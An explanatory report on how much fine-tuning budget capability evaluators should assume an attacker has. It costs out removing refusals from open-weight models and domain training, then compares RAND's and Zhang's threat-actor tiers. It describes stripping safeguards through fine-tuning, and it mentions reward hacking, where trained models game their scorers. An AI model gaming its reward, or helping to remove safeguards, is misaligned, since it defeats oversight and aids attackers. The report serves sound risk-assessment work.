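# How much fine-tuning to assume an attacker can afford when testing AI models for dangerous capabilities

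## Why a fine-tuning test has to assume a budget

A capability assessment tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, for example by helping them make a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and many have promised to add safeguards or hold the model back if the results are bad enough. In some assessments, the testers train the model further before testing it, because an attacker with a copy could do that too. They then have to assume a budget, which is the amount of data, expert labour, computing, money and time the attacker would put into the training. Two teams that assume different budgets can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

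*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes three kinds of capability assessment. Automated tests give the model questions or tasks and score its responses. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. Human uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary internet search. In one such trial, from March 2026, novices with access to leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices without access. Zhang objects that readers treat the results of all these methods as context-free measurements, when they depend on who the testers imagined using the model, with what tools and for how long. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, likewise holds that nobody can define a dangerous capability without a threat model, meaning a description of the attacker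 and the attack.

### What fine-tuning does

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training the model on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning means training the finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. It has two main forms.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples that pair a prompt with the answer the trainer wants, which somebody has to write or collect. For each example, the training program computes the probability p that the model currently gives to the wanted answer, calculates a loss of −log p, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so an answer that the model gave a probability of 1 in 256 has a loss of 8 bits, and one that it gave a probability of 1 in 2 has a loss of 1 bit.

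Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a program can score, but doesn't need written answers to them. The model attempts a task many times, the program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Capture-the-flag challenges, which are security exercises where the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text, suit this well because a program can check whether the string is right.

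Testing only the released model leaves out what an attacker could do by fine-tuning it. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses gets a low score whatever its capabilities. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this the key flaw of earlier tests. Their example is gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. The released version scored 0.0 on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing, so this score does not measure what it could do for an attacker.

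Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and fine-tune it without supervision. When Amazon (2026) released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, it advertised that users could run the model on their own hardware and customise it with their own data. Attackers can do the same for as long as the files exist. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, point out that people have repeatedly drawn previously unnoticed abilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

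Few developers run adversarial fine-tuning tests. As of March 2026, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). In July 2026, Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* described another, a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst-case capabilities of the company's Inkling models.

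### Removing refusals and teaching a field

An attacker might fine-tune a model to stop it from refusing harmful requests (refusal removal) or to make it more capable in a particular field, such as virology or hacking (domain training). The two kinds of training differ greatly in price.

Removing refusals is usually the cheap kind of fine-tuning, because it only changes whether the model shares what it already knows. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They add that even an attack lasting thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they leave open whether obtaining the training data could slow an attacker down. They think enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make the attack more expensive.

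Domain training needs material that teaches the field. Wallace and colleagues write that data for frontier capabilities requires careful curation by domain experts, and that some of the biology datasets they used probably took more expertise to assemble than a novice has. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* makes a similar distinction between prompting a "helpful-only" model, one that no longer refuses, and fine-tuning a model for one particular dangerous task. A developer can test many capabilities with the same helpful-only model but has to repeat task-specific training for each one.

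The line between the two blurs when a model has an ability that ordinary prompting does not bring out. Fine-tuning on virology questions may then look like teaching when it is mostly elicitation, the general name for work that brings out the most a model can do. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give a way to tell the cases apart. They record the loss on each training answer just before the model trains on it, subtract the average loss that the finished model still has on fresh questions of the same kind, and add up the differences over the first pass through the data:

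excess description length = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final loss on fresh examples)

The sum measures how much usable information the training put into the model. Suppose two hypothetical models start at a loss of 8 bits per answer and finish at 1. The first drops to 1 after a single example, so its sum is 8 − 1 = 7 bits. The second needs 1,000 examples, with an average loss of 4 bits over those examples, so its sum is 1,000 × (4 − 1) = 3,000 bits. The second model had to learn the ability from the training, while the first already had it and a single example was enough to bring it out.

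Donoway and colleagues note that a latent ability can look identical to an absent one if the tester compares models only before fine-tuning. An attacker with few resources might unlock a latent ability, while teaching a model an absent one takes more resources, in a more predictable amount. *Bits That Count* reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and that in many cases a few bits from a single example unlock much of what a model can do. Those experiments covered tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions, so applying the result to weapons-relevant skills is an extrapolation, but a tester has no obvious reason to assume those skills behave differently.

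### Open, stolen and hosted models

What an attacker can do also depends on how they reach the model. With open weights, anyone could be an attacker, including people with almost no money. They can use any training method, nobody sees their data, and the developer cannot recall the files. Filters that ran on the developer's servers no longer apply. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, accounts for this in its release policy. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the company assesses open release and hosted access separately, and turns off the server-side safeguards when it tests any model it intends to open. But turning them off does not change the model's parameters, so a test that does only this assumes an attacker with a fine-tuning budget of zero.

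Someone who steals a model's weights has the same technical freedom as someone who downloads an open model, but fewer people are in a position to steal them. Zhang quotes Google DeepMind's safety framework, which argues that the low- and medium-resourced actors who would gain most from help with weapons are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. If that is right, a test for the stolen-weights case should assume a richer attacker than a test for an open release, since anyone able to break into a leading AI company can probably also pay for a training run. The argument no longer holds if the thief posts the weights online, because anyone can then download them.

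Some companies sell fine-tuning through an interface. The customer uploads data, and the provider trains the model and hosts the result without handing over the weights. The attacker no longer needs chips or much engineering skill, which lowers the cost. But the provider chooses which training methods to offer and can check who its customers are, read their data and shut their accounts. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers undermined models through such interfaces anyway, and they list detecting disguised harmful data as an open problem. An attacker using a hosted model therefore has to put some effort into not getting caught, which an attacker with downloaded weights doesn't. Thinking Machines treats hosted fine-tuning as one possible stage toward open release, because it lets a developer learn from wider access before making that access permanent.

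### One model, many scores

All of this means that a model has no single capability score for an assessment to discover. The result is a function of two things:

capability = f(model, budget)

Here f(M, B) is the highest score anyone could get out of model M by spending no more than B. It can never fall as the budget grows, because an attacker with more money can still do everything a poorer one could. A dangerous score at a small budget therefore means that a score at least as high is possible at every larger budget, but a reassuring score at a small budget doesn't rule out a dangerous one at a larger budget. Testers also try only some of the possible methods at the budget they test, so their result is a lower bound on f(M, B). David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, made a similar point to the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026, saying that existing tests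 can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe.

The invented figures below are for one model on one biology test, where the developer treats a score of 60 or more as dangerous.

| Assumed budget | What the attacker does | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Uses the model as released | 3 | Not dangerous |
| $300 and a weekend | Removes refusals with a public dataset | 44 | Not dangerous |
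| $400,000, six months and a small team with biologists | Removes refusals, then adds domain training | 67 | Dangerous |

All three rows describe the same model. A developer who stopped at the second row could publish a careful test and release the weights in good conscience, while one who went on to the third would withhold them. The table also doesn't show the budget at which the score crosses 60, which might be $5,000 or $350,000. That budget matters more for a release decision than any of the three scores, because the developer needs to know whether the attackers it worries about can afford it.

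*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measured a curve of this kind, with performance plotted against the number of parameters that fine-tuning may change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent of it. The relationship fit an S-shaped curve. The number of parameters trained doesn't measure what an attacker would spend, but on the steep part of such a curve, a modest change in assumed effort changes the score a lot.

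How carefully a model is fine-tuned matters as much as how much it is fine-tuned. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier studies of fine-tuning and safety for their seemingly random settings. It also reports that fine-tuned models can answer safety prompts with incoherent text, which automated judges grade unreliably. An attacker would discard a model botched in this way and try again, so its score does not show the most that the budget can buy.

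A budget of zero, then, understates the risk whenever someone can fine-tune the model. An unlimited budget makes the test uninformative, because with enough data, labour and computing almost any model can be taught almost anything. The original training of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). An attacker who could match that, and had the necessary data and staff, could build a comparable model from scratch without downloading this one. At that budget f(M, B) is much the same whichever M the tester starts from, so every model fails and the test gives no reason to withhold one and release another. The marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what attackers can already do by other means, is also almost zero, because this attacker could do the same things without the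 model.

A small network can hold only so much, and even a large fine-tuning budget can produce little improvement. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on hacking challenges, for example, its scores hardly changed. This result comes from one model and one training effort, but testers who assumed an unlimited budget would have had to disregard it, because they could always have tried more training.

Instead of choosing one budget, a developer could publish the whole curve of capability against amount of fine-tuning and let readers pick the point that matches the attacker they have in mind. That would be better than a single figure, but each point requires its own training run, the curve has to end somewhere, and the developer must still decide whether to release the weights. OpenAI's model card calls for testing to cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model",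 but testers have to turn "reasonable" and "feasibly" into amounts. They have to decide whether to assume the budget of a lone novice, a criminal group or a state, and they need a better reason for stopping at a given amount than having run out of time or money themselves.

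## What the budget consists of: examples, expert labour, GPU hours, money and time

An assumed budget has five parts, each with its own unit. Testers count training data in examples or in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Expert labour is the hours people spend writing and checking examples, building tasks and running the training. Computing is measured in GPU hours, and one GPU hour is an hour's use of one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that trains most language models. Money should cover everything the attacker has to pay for, though people who quote a figure often count only the chips. Time is the weeks or months from the start of the project to a working model.

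Some parts of the budget are easy to convert into others. Anyone who knows the amount of training text and the size of the model can estimate the GPU hours and convert them to money at the market price. Expert labour is harder to convert to money because its price depends on who is hiring and for what.

### From examples to dollars

The standard estimate of the computing in a training run is:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

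The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly twice as much arithmetic, which adds the other four. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token, the formula counts only the ones in use. It also leaves out some extra arithmetic that becomes noticeable with very long texts.

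Two further steps turn operations into money:

GPU hours = training computation ÷ (effective operations per second × 3,600)

cost = GPU hours × rental price

The calculation has to use the chip's effective speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100, a widely rented data-centre chip, has a rated peak of about 10^15 operations per second in the number format that most training uses. A competent team might get 4 × 10^14, while a less skilled team might get half that and so pay twice as much for the same training.

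Suppose an attacker wants to teach a 70-billion-parameter model a specialised field and has experts write 5,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each. That makes 10 million tokens, so training takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 operations. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, this takes 10,500 seconds, or 2.9 GPU hours. Renting an H100 cost $2.95 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), so the training run costs about $8.60.

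If an expert takes one hour to write each example and charges $100 an hour, writing 5,000 examples costs $500,000, about 58,000 times the cost of the computing.

| Part | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,000 (10 million tokens) | Counted under labour |
| Expert labour | 5,000 hours | $500,000 |
| Computing | 2.9 GPU hours | $8.60 |
| Time | About three months with ten full-time experts | – |

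The training itself adds almost no time. Adjusting every parameter of a model this size with the usual method takes about 1.1 terabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the attacker would probably rent 16 chips at once, which would finish the training in 11 minutes.

The rental price hardly affects the budget. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals were $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). At those prices, the run would cost $8.00 and $10.30 respectively. The labour assumptions matter far more. If the experts needed only six minutes per example, the attacker would save $450,000, and labour would still cost nearly 6,000 times as much as computing. To estimate this budget better, a tester should find out how long the examples take to write and can more or less ignore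 the price of chips.

The same formulas can be used to calculate how much training a given budget buys. OpenAI assumed a seven-figure computing budget in its test of gpt-oss. The bottom of that range, $1 million, rents about 339,000 GPU hours at $2.95 an hour, which is enough to train the 70-billion-parameter model on 1.16 trillion tokens. Experts would charge $58 billion to write that much text at the rate above. No specialised field has anything like a trillion tokens of good training material, so unless the attacker used a method that generates its own training text, they would run out of material worth training on long before they ran out of GPU hours.

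### Why reinforcement learning breaks the estimate

Reinforcement learning is such a method. *TOKEN BUNCHER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about protecting models from harmful fine-tuning, divides a typical round of it into four stages: generating attempts, scoring them, comparing the scores with a baseline and adjusting the parameters. The formula above covers only the last stage, and using it requires knowing how many tokens the model will have generated by then.

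Suppose an attacker has 500 scored tasks, and each attempt at a task runs to 20,000 tokens. One attempt at every task comes to 10 million tokens, the same as in the supervised example, for which the formula again gives 2.9 GPU hours. But if the model makes 16 attempts at each task and goes through the whole set 10 times, it trains on 1.6 billion tokens, which takes 467 GPU hours.

It also has to generate those tokens. Generation needs only about 2 operations per parameter per token, because the parameters aren't being adjusted. But chips do it inefficiently, since the model must finish one token before it starts the next. If the effective speed falls to a tenth, generation takes another 1,556 GPU hours. The total is about 2,020 GPU hours, or $6,000, nearly 700 times the formula's estimate.

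The multiplier varies a lot with the method and the tasks. Proximal policy optimisation, a common method, typically needs a second model as large as the first to help judge the attempts, but other methods don't. Short tasks take much less compute than long ones. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, 100 steps of reinforcement learning took about as many GPU hours as 500 steps of supervised fine-tuning, so each reinforcement learning step used five to seven times as many. A hacking challenge in which the model runs commands, reads the results and tries again is closer to the 20,000-token case, or well beyond it.

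Someone also has to build the scored tasks. If each of the 500 tasks takes an engineer an eight-hour day at $100 an hour, they cost $400,000 in total. Labour still costs more than computing, but about 67 times as much rather than 58,000 times. The type of labour also differs from that in the supervised example. Many hacking exercises that a program can score are already public, but no program can reliably check whether a laboratory procedure would work. A biology task therefore needs either a specialist to write the scoring rules or an approximate scorer, which the model may learn to exploit.

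### Failed runs and tuning

All these sums are for training that works the first time, which it seldom does. The attacker has to choose the learning rate (how large each adjustment to the parameters is), the training length (how many times to go through the data) and the mixture of training material. Trying every combination of four learning rates, three training lengths and three mixtures takes 36 runs. That raises the computing bill from $8.60 to about $310 for the supervised example, which is still trivial, and from $6,000 to about $215,000 for the reinforcement-learning example, which is more than half of what the tasks cost to build. An engineer who spends three months on the runs adds roughly $50,000 in either case.

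A training run can also finish without errors and still be useless. Feng and colleagues observed reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what the trainer wanted. In extreme cases, their models learned to give answers that scored as highly harmful but people judged harmless. An attacker would need someone who knows the field to notice this, and would then have to fix the scoring and train again.

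The GPU hours that researchers publish often cover only a single run, so a reader who wants the attacker's total has to add the failed runs. Testers who assume an attacker has the time and money for 36 runs, but make only one themselves, have tested a smaller budget than the one they wrote down.

### A published comparison

Feng and colleagues give one of the few explicit cost comparisons. They fine-tuned three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests. Each run took between 1.00 and 1.83 hours on an H200, an Nvidia chip with more memory than the H100. They compared this with three instruction-tuning projects by other teams, which started from a base model that had only learned to continue text and taught it to follow instructions. Those projects took 500 to 2,560 GPU hours, which the paper describes as about 270 to 1,400 times as expensive as the fine-tuning.

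The comparison supports the view that removing refusals is cheap and that an attacker would rather modify a finished model than start from an earlier stage. The size of the ratio is less certain, because the GPU hours come from three kinds of chip (H200, H100 and the older A100) whose hours are not equivalent. The first EconoTimes article priced an H200 at $6.88 an hour, more than twice as much as an H100. At those prices, the longest fine-tuning run costs $12.60 and the cheapest from-scratch project costs $1,475, so the ratio falls from about 270 to 117.

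The dollar amounts also cast doubt on Feng and colleagues' description of their attacker as someone who can afford to fine-tune the model but not to carry out the longer training. Many individuals could afford $1,475. If anything keeps such a person from training a base model into a harmful assistant, it is more likely to be a lack of skill or data than a lack of chips. The $1,475 project, the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 3, used 940,000 training samples. Those would have cost $94 million to write at one expert hour each, but the institute gives them away for free.

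The paper's cost table has no column for labour or data. This may not distort the cost of refusal removal much, since the material is easy to get, but it would leave out nearly all of the cost of domain training.

### Swapping one part for another

An attacker who is short of one part of the budget can sometimes use more of another. For example, doubling the number of GPUs nearly halves the time a run takes, up to a point. Using the 339,000 GPU hours that $1 million buys would take two weeks on 1,000 GPUs and nearly five years on eight.

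An attacker with money can usually get chips, but not always immediately. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that in early 2026, on-demand rental capacity had sold out across all GPU types and the customers who held it would not give it up. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. A shortage like the one in early 2026 would hardly affect an attacker who needs 16 chips for 11 minutes, but it could delay by months one who needs 1,000 for two weeks. A large order from an unknown customer may also attract questions.

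An existing public dataset can replace expert labour. Using one would remove the $500,000 cost in the worked example, but the attacker would then depend on what people have published. Such data are plentiful for general chemistry and hacking exercises but scarcer for the steps that make a weapon work. A tester who assumes all the data must be newly written will overstate the cost, possibly by a factor of thousands. Testers can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that free data are as good as data made for the purpose.

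Another model could also write the examples. In a report on protecting model weights from theft, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited an estimate that running a leading model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. At that rate, 10 million tokens cost under $50. Having a specialist spend five minutes checking each of the 5,000 examples would add about $42,000, for a total of less than a tenth of the original $500,000. This works only if the model writing the examples can already produce the material accurately and doesn't refuse. In that case, the attacker already has a source of the dangerous knowledge, and fine-tuning a second model may add little risk. If no available model can produce the material, the attacker would still have to hire people.

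Money helps an attacker least with hiring people. A company that needs ten virologists for three months can advertise, but an attacker has to find ten who will help with something criminal, or who won't work out what the work is for, and any of them might go to the police. Paying $300 an hour instead of $100 does not help much, since the difficulty is trust and secrecy. One willing expert working alone at 2,000 hours a year would need two and a half years to write the 5,000 examples. A rich group without the right contacts may therefore be less able to do domain training than a poor one that includes a specialist.

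### Total and marginal cost

In the worked example, the attacker pays for everything from the start, but many attackers would already have some of what they need. RAND points out that analysts commonly judge an attack by its full price, for example $500,000 to buy or develop a way of breaking into the Chrome browser. For a state that already maintains such tools, the marginal cost of one more operation is much lower, because the state has already paid for the tools and can reuse them.

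RAND was writing about the theft of model weights, so applying its point to fine-tuning is an inference, but the cost structure is similar. A state with a weapons programme already employs people who know the field, and it may also own a computing cluster and have staff who train models for other purposes. It doesn't need to spend new money on these resources to fine-tune a model. Ten specialists on the payroll can write 5,000 examples in three months for no extra money, although they have to put off their other work.

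The same thing happens on a smaller scale to anyone who fine-tunes more than once. The first model costs $500,008.60. When a better open-weight model comes out six months later, the attacker already has the examples, so retraining costs only another $8.60 if the new model is the same size, plus some tuning. Over ten models, the average is about $50,000 each. A developer who assumes that domain training costs half a million dollars, and that few attackers would pay that much for one model, overestimates the cost for any attacker who kept the dataset from an earlier model.

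Total cost still matters for an attacker who has nothing yet, because that person has to raise all of it before getting any result. Whether to use total or marginal cost depends on what the attacker already owns, so the assumed budget has to include a list of starting assets. The testers' own accounts are a poor guide to either figure. An AI company has the training software, clusters and staff before the test begins, so its spending on the test is the marginal cost for an unusually well-equipped organisation. A newcomer would pay more for the same result, while a state programme with years of unpublished data might pay less.

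### Whether one dollar figure can stand for all of it

A single sum in dollars is easy to compare and to write into a policy. It works acceptably for computing, where prices are public and most buyers pay similar amounts, but even then the number of GPU hours it buys changes with the market. The H100 index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* was $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026. A policy that limited the attacker's computing to $1 million would have allowed 151,000 GPU hours at the earlier price and 357,000 at the later one.

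A single dollar total leaves out too much about how the budget was spent. Two teams could each assume an attacker with $500,000 and run very different tests. One spends nearly all of it on specialists, who write 5,000 new examples, and trains for three hours. The other downloads public datasets and spends everything on 169,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. Both would truthfully report a $500,000 test, but the first tested what an attacker with access to willing experts could do, while the second tested an attacker with money and good engineers but no such access. If only the first test finds a dangerous capability, the expert examples could be the reason, but a reader who saw only the dollar totals would have no way to suspect that.

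A dollar total is a useful summary when the separate items are listed with it. For the worked example, the full budget might be stated as 5,000 new examples, ten trusted specialists for three months, one engineer, up to 36 training runs of three GPU hours each, no existing dataset, and about $550,000 in all. A reader who thinks the attacker of concern could never recruit ten specialists can remove them, leaving an engineer, about $310 of computing and whatever data are already public.

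## Threat-actor tiers and the resources attached to them

The worked example in the previous section came to about $550,000, most of it for ten specialists. How much that should worry a developer depends on who could raise the money, so assessors usually choose a threat-actor tier, a class of attacker with a given level of skill and resources, such as a lone novice, a criminal group or a state. They can then put as much effort into the test as an attacker in that tier could.

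A threat-actor tier can set a fine-tuning budget only if it gives the attacker's resources in numbers. RAND published a set of tiers with numbers in 2024, and Zhang proposed another in June 2026, in a master's project at Tsinghua University. Zhang also found that several company policies use labels such as "well-resourced", which have no numbers attached.

### RAND's operational capacity levels

RAND developed its five levels for its report on weight theft, drawing on interviews with 32 experts.

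| Level | People and skill | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure |
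| OC4 | 100 people with experience in fields such as cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

These levels describe operations, so one attacker can appear at several of them. According to RAND, the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most. A tester who assumes the attacker is "a state" therefore still has to choose between a budget of $10 million (OC4) and $1 billion (OC5).

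Each budget is for one operation and comes on top of whatever the attacker already owns, so it is closer to a marginal cost than a total cost. The definitions leave open whether it also covers wages. At $100 an hour, 100 people working for a year would cost $20 million, twice the OC4 budget, so either they work for less or the state pays them from another account. A tester who excludes wages from the $10 million is assuming a much richer attacker than one who includes them.

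The $550,000 example fits OC3 well on headcount, time and money, but not on skill. The ten people at OC3 are security professionals, and the example needs ten specialists in the field the model is to learn. RAND's scale does not measure whether an attacker could recruit virologists.

More importantly, RAND's budgets are for stealing a model, not fine-tuning it. RAND noted that there is no value in securing copies of a model that is already public, so its report doesn't cover open-weight models, which are the main reason for running fine-tuning tests. Even if the model is stolen, the OC3 attacker may have spent the $1 million on breaking in. A tester who allows another $1 million for training is in effect assuming an attacker with $2 million.

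RAND also put insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes an investment comparable to defending against a ten-person hacking team, although a disgruntled employee has far less money and expertise. This grouping makes sense for a company setting its security budget, but it makes the level a poor guide to what an attacker can spend. An employee who copied the weights might have only a few thousand dollars to fine-tune them.

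*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, reuses the five definitions unchanged to discuss theft of the techniques and know-how behind AI models. The levels evidently apply to different targets of theft, but they don't specify fine-tuning budgets. The report describes fine-tuning as relatively cheap and straightforward, and warns that small teams or even individuals could use such methods to make public models more capable. That would put at least some fine-tuning within reach of OC1 or OC2, though the report gives no figure for the cost.

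### Zhang's attributes and money tiers

RAND acknowledged that its single scale simplifies attackers who differ in several ways at once. Zhang, who used RAND's levels as one source, rates an attacker separately on six attributes:

- technical sophistication, the ability to run, extend or modify an AI model
- prior domain knowledge, for example of microbiology or hacking
- organisational capacity, which covers the size and structure of the group
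- operational infrastructure, meaning the equipment and facilities the attacker already has
- financial capacity, the money available to acquire more
- time horizon, including preparation.

Infrastructure has four tiers and the other five attributes have five each, so there are 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 possible profiles, compared with RAND's five levels.

Zhang set the boundaries between the budget tiers by looking for clusters in attackers' past spending, then checked them against the prices of laboratories, hacking tools and AI. Amounts are in 2026 dollars. The last column shows how much H100 time the maximum budget in each tier would rent at $2.95 an hour.

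| Money tier | Range | Past spending | AI costs at this level | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Under $1,000 | Stabbing of a British MP in 2010, at most about $75 | Subscription to a leading model | 339 |
| Low | $1,000–50,000 | Most of forty European terrorist plots | Heavy use of a hosted model | 17,000 |
| Moderate | $50,000–1 million | September 11 attacks, about $900,000 | GPU cluster for fine-tuning | 339,000 |
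| High | $1–10 million | Conti ransomware group | Large-scale malicious fine-tuning | 3.4 million |
| Substantial | Over $10 million | Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme, about $69 million | Training a frontier model from scratch | No limit |

### What past attackers spent and what they could have spent

The evidence is best for the lowest tiers. Oftedal (2015), in *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, used court documents and media reports to estimate what forty cells' plots cost between 1994 and 2013. Ten cost less than $1,000, including three that ended before the plotters had spent anything. Another 25 cost between $1,000 and $20,000, three cost more than $20,000, and two lacked enough information for an estimate. At least 35 of the forty therefore fall in Zhang's two lowest tiers.

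These figures are somewhat low. Oftedal left out food and lodging, and counted only the money already spent when a plot was disrupted. The cells also used training camps and propaganda that larger networks had paid for. But in almost a third of the cases the plotters seemed short of money, so what a small cell spent is probably a fair guide to what it could afford.

The cost of an attack is a much worse guide to the resources of large organisations. The 9/11 Commission put the cost of the September 11 plot at $400,000–500,000, and Zhang's $900,000 is roughly the upper end of that range after inflation. Al-Qaeda's annual budget at the time was about $30 million, an estimate that the Washington Institute attributes to the CIA. Reason's *Terror on a Budget* quotes the Commission's staff as saying that al-Qaeda could easily have replaced the money if it had lost one source. Al-Qaeda's annual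 budget puts it two tiers above the Moderate tier suggested by the cost of the attack.

The same is true of Conti, a criminal group that extorted money by locking victims' computer systems. It spent an estimated $6 million on salaries, tools and services between January 2021 and February 2022, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conti Group Spent $6m on Salaries, Tools and Services in a Year*. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that Conti took in at least $180 million in 2021, thirty times as much. The $6 million also covered 14 months of running a business with 65 to more than 100 employees, whereas each of Oftedal's figures covers one plot. So Zhang's ladder combines the cost of single attacks with the running costs of a company and of a weapons programme.

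For an organisation with other activities, the cost of a past attack is closer to a minimum estimate of what it could spend. This is a reason to place established groups a tier or two above what their past attacks cost. But they wouldn't necessarily spend everything they have on AI. According to the Washington Institute, Al-Qaeda's finance chief refused to fund a trip to get a visa for the September 11 plot, until Osama bin Laden overruled him.

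None of these attackers was paying for fine-tuning, and most of the plots involved bombs, guns or knives. Attackers who want unconventional weapons may plan to spend much more. Dhiren Barot, who led one of the cells Oftedal studied, budgeted £70,000 (then $128,000) for a radioactive "dirty bomb", more than six times the $20,000 that nearly all the other plots stayed below. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent far more. These two cases are more relevant to a biological or chemical capability assessment than a knife attack is, but they are limited evidence for setting a tier.

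Zhang describes the top tier as preliminary because little is known about expensive operations. RAND had a similar problem, as its experts agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers could do than about OC1 to OC3. Zhang's top tier also has no upper limit, so it includes both Aum's $69 million programme and a state operation costing $1 billion. A tester can infer from this tier that the attacker is rich, but has to find a budget figure elsewhere.

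Aum's record also shows why ability shouldn't be inferred from money. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) found that the cult failed to make a biological weapon capable of mass casualties despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and high motivation. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) blame the problems in its nuclear and chemical work on fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. Zhang's attributes cover an organisation's structure but not its leaders' judgement.

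The time tiers rest on similar proxies. Zhang cites a database of 1,360 American terrorism cases, 272 of which had usable dates. About half of those 272 took longer than 95 days from the first preparations, so a plot that spent three months writing training examples would not be unusually slow. For cyberattacks, Zhang uses the median time between a break-in and its detection, which was 14 days in 2025. This measure excludes preparation before the break-in, including any fine-tuning, and Zhang acknowledges that the two datasets measure different phases of an attack.

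### Where fine-tuning falls

Zhang puts buying a GPU cluster for fine-tuning in the Moderate tier and cites a price of about $40,000 for one H100, so the tier's budget of $50,000 to $1 million buys between one and 25 chips. The 16 chips in the earlier supervised example would cost $640,000 to buy, but renting them for the 11 minutes of training costs $8.60. The Moderate tier fits an attacker who insists on owning the hardware, perhaps so that no rental company can see what it is for. An attacker who rents could make all 36 tuning runs for about $310, which is in the Minimal tier.

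Zhang places large-scale malicious fine-tuning in the High tier, citing OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. That test reflects OpenAI's estimate of what an attacker might spend, and no attacker is known to have spent that much. Another developer who used the tier to justify a seven-figure test would therefore be relying on OpenAI's judgement.

The High tier also covers much more than fine-tuning. A budget in the upper part of the tier would be enough for gpt-oss-120b's original training, which took 2.1 million GPU hours and would cost about $6.2 million at $2.95 per GPU hour.

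The tiers are so wide that choosing one doesn't determine the budget. An attacker with $60,000 and one with $900,000 are both in the Moderate tier, but only the richer one can afford the $550,000 example. Testing at the top of the tier is safer, but if the result is dangerous, some cheaper runs are needed to find out how many of the poorer attackers could do the same.

An attacker who wants to fine-tune a model needs someone who can do the training, as well as money. Zhang sorts attackers into five skill tiers: Basic (can write prompts), Intermediate (can run a model themselves), Advanced (can build software around a model), Expert (can change a model's weights) and Pioneer (can make breakthroughs). Zhang recommends matching the test to the tier, with jailbreak prompts for a Basic attacker and fine-tuning for an Expert one. A tester who followed this strictly would assume a fine-tuning budget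 of zero for anyone in the first three tiers, however rich they were.

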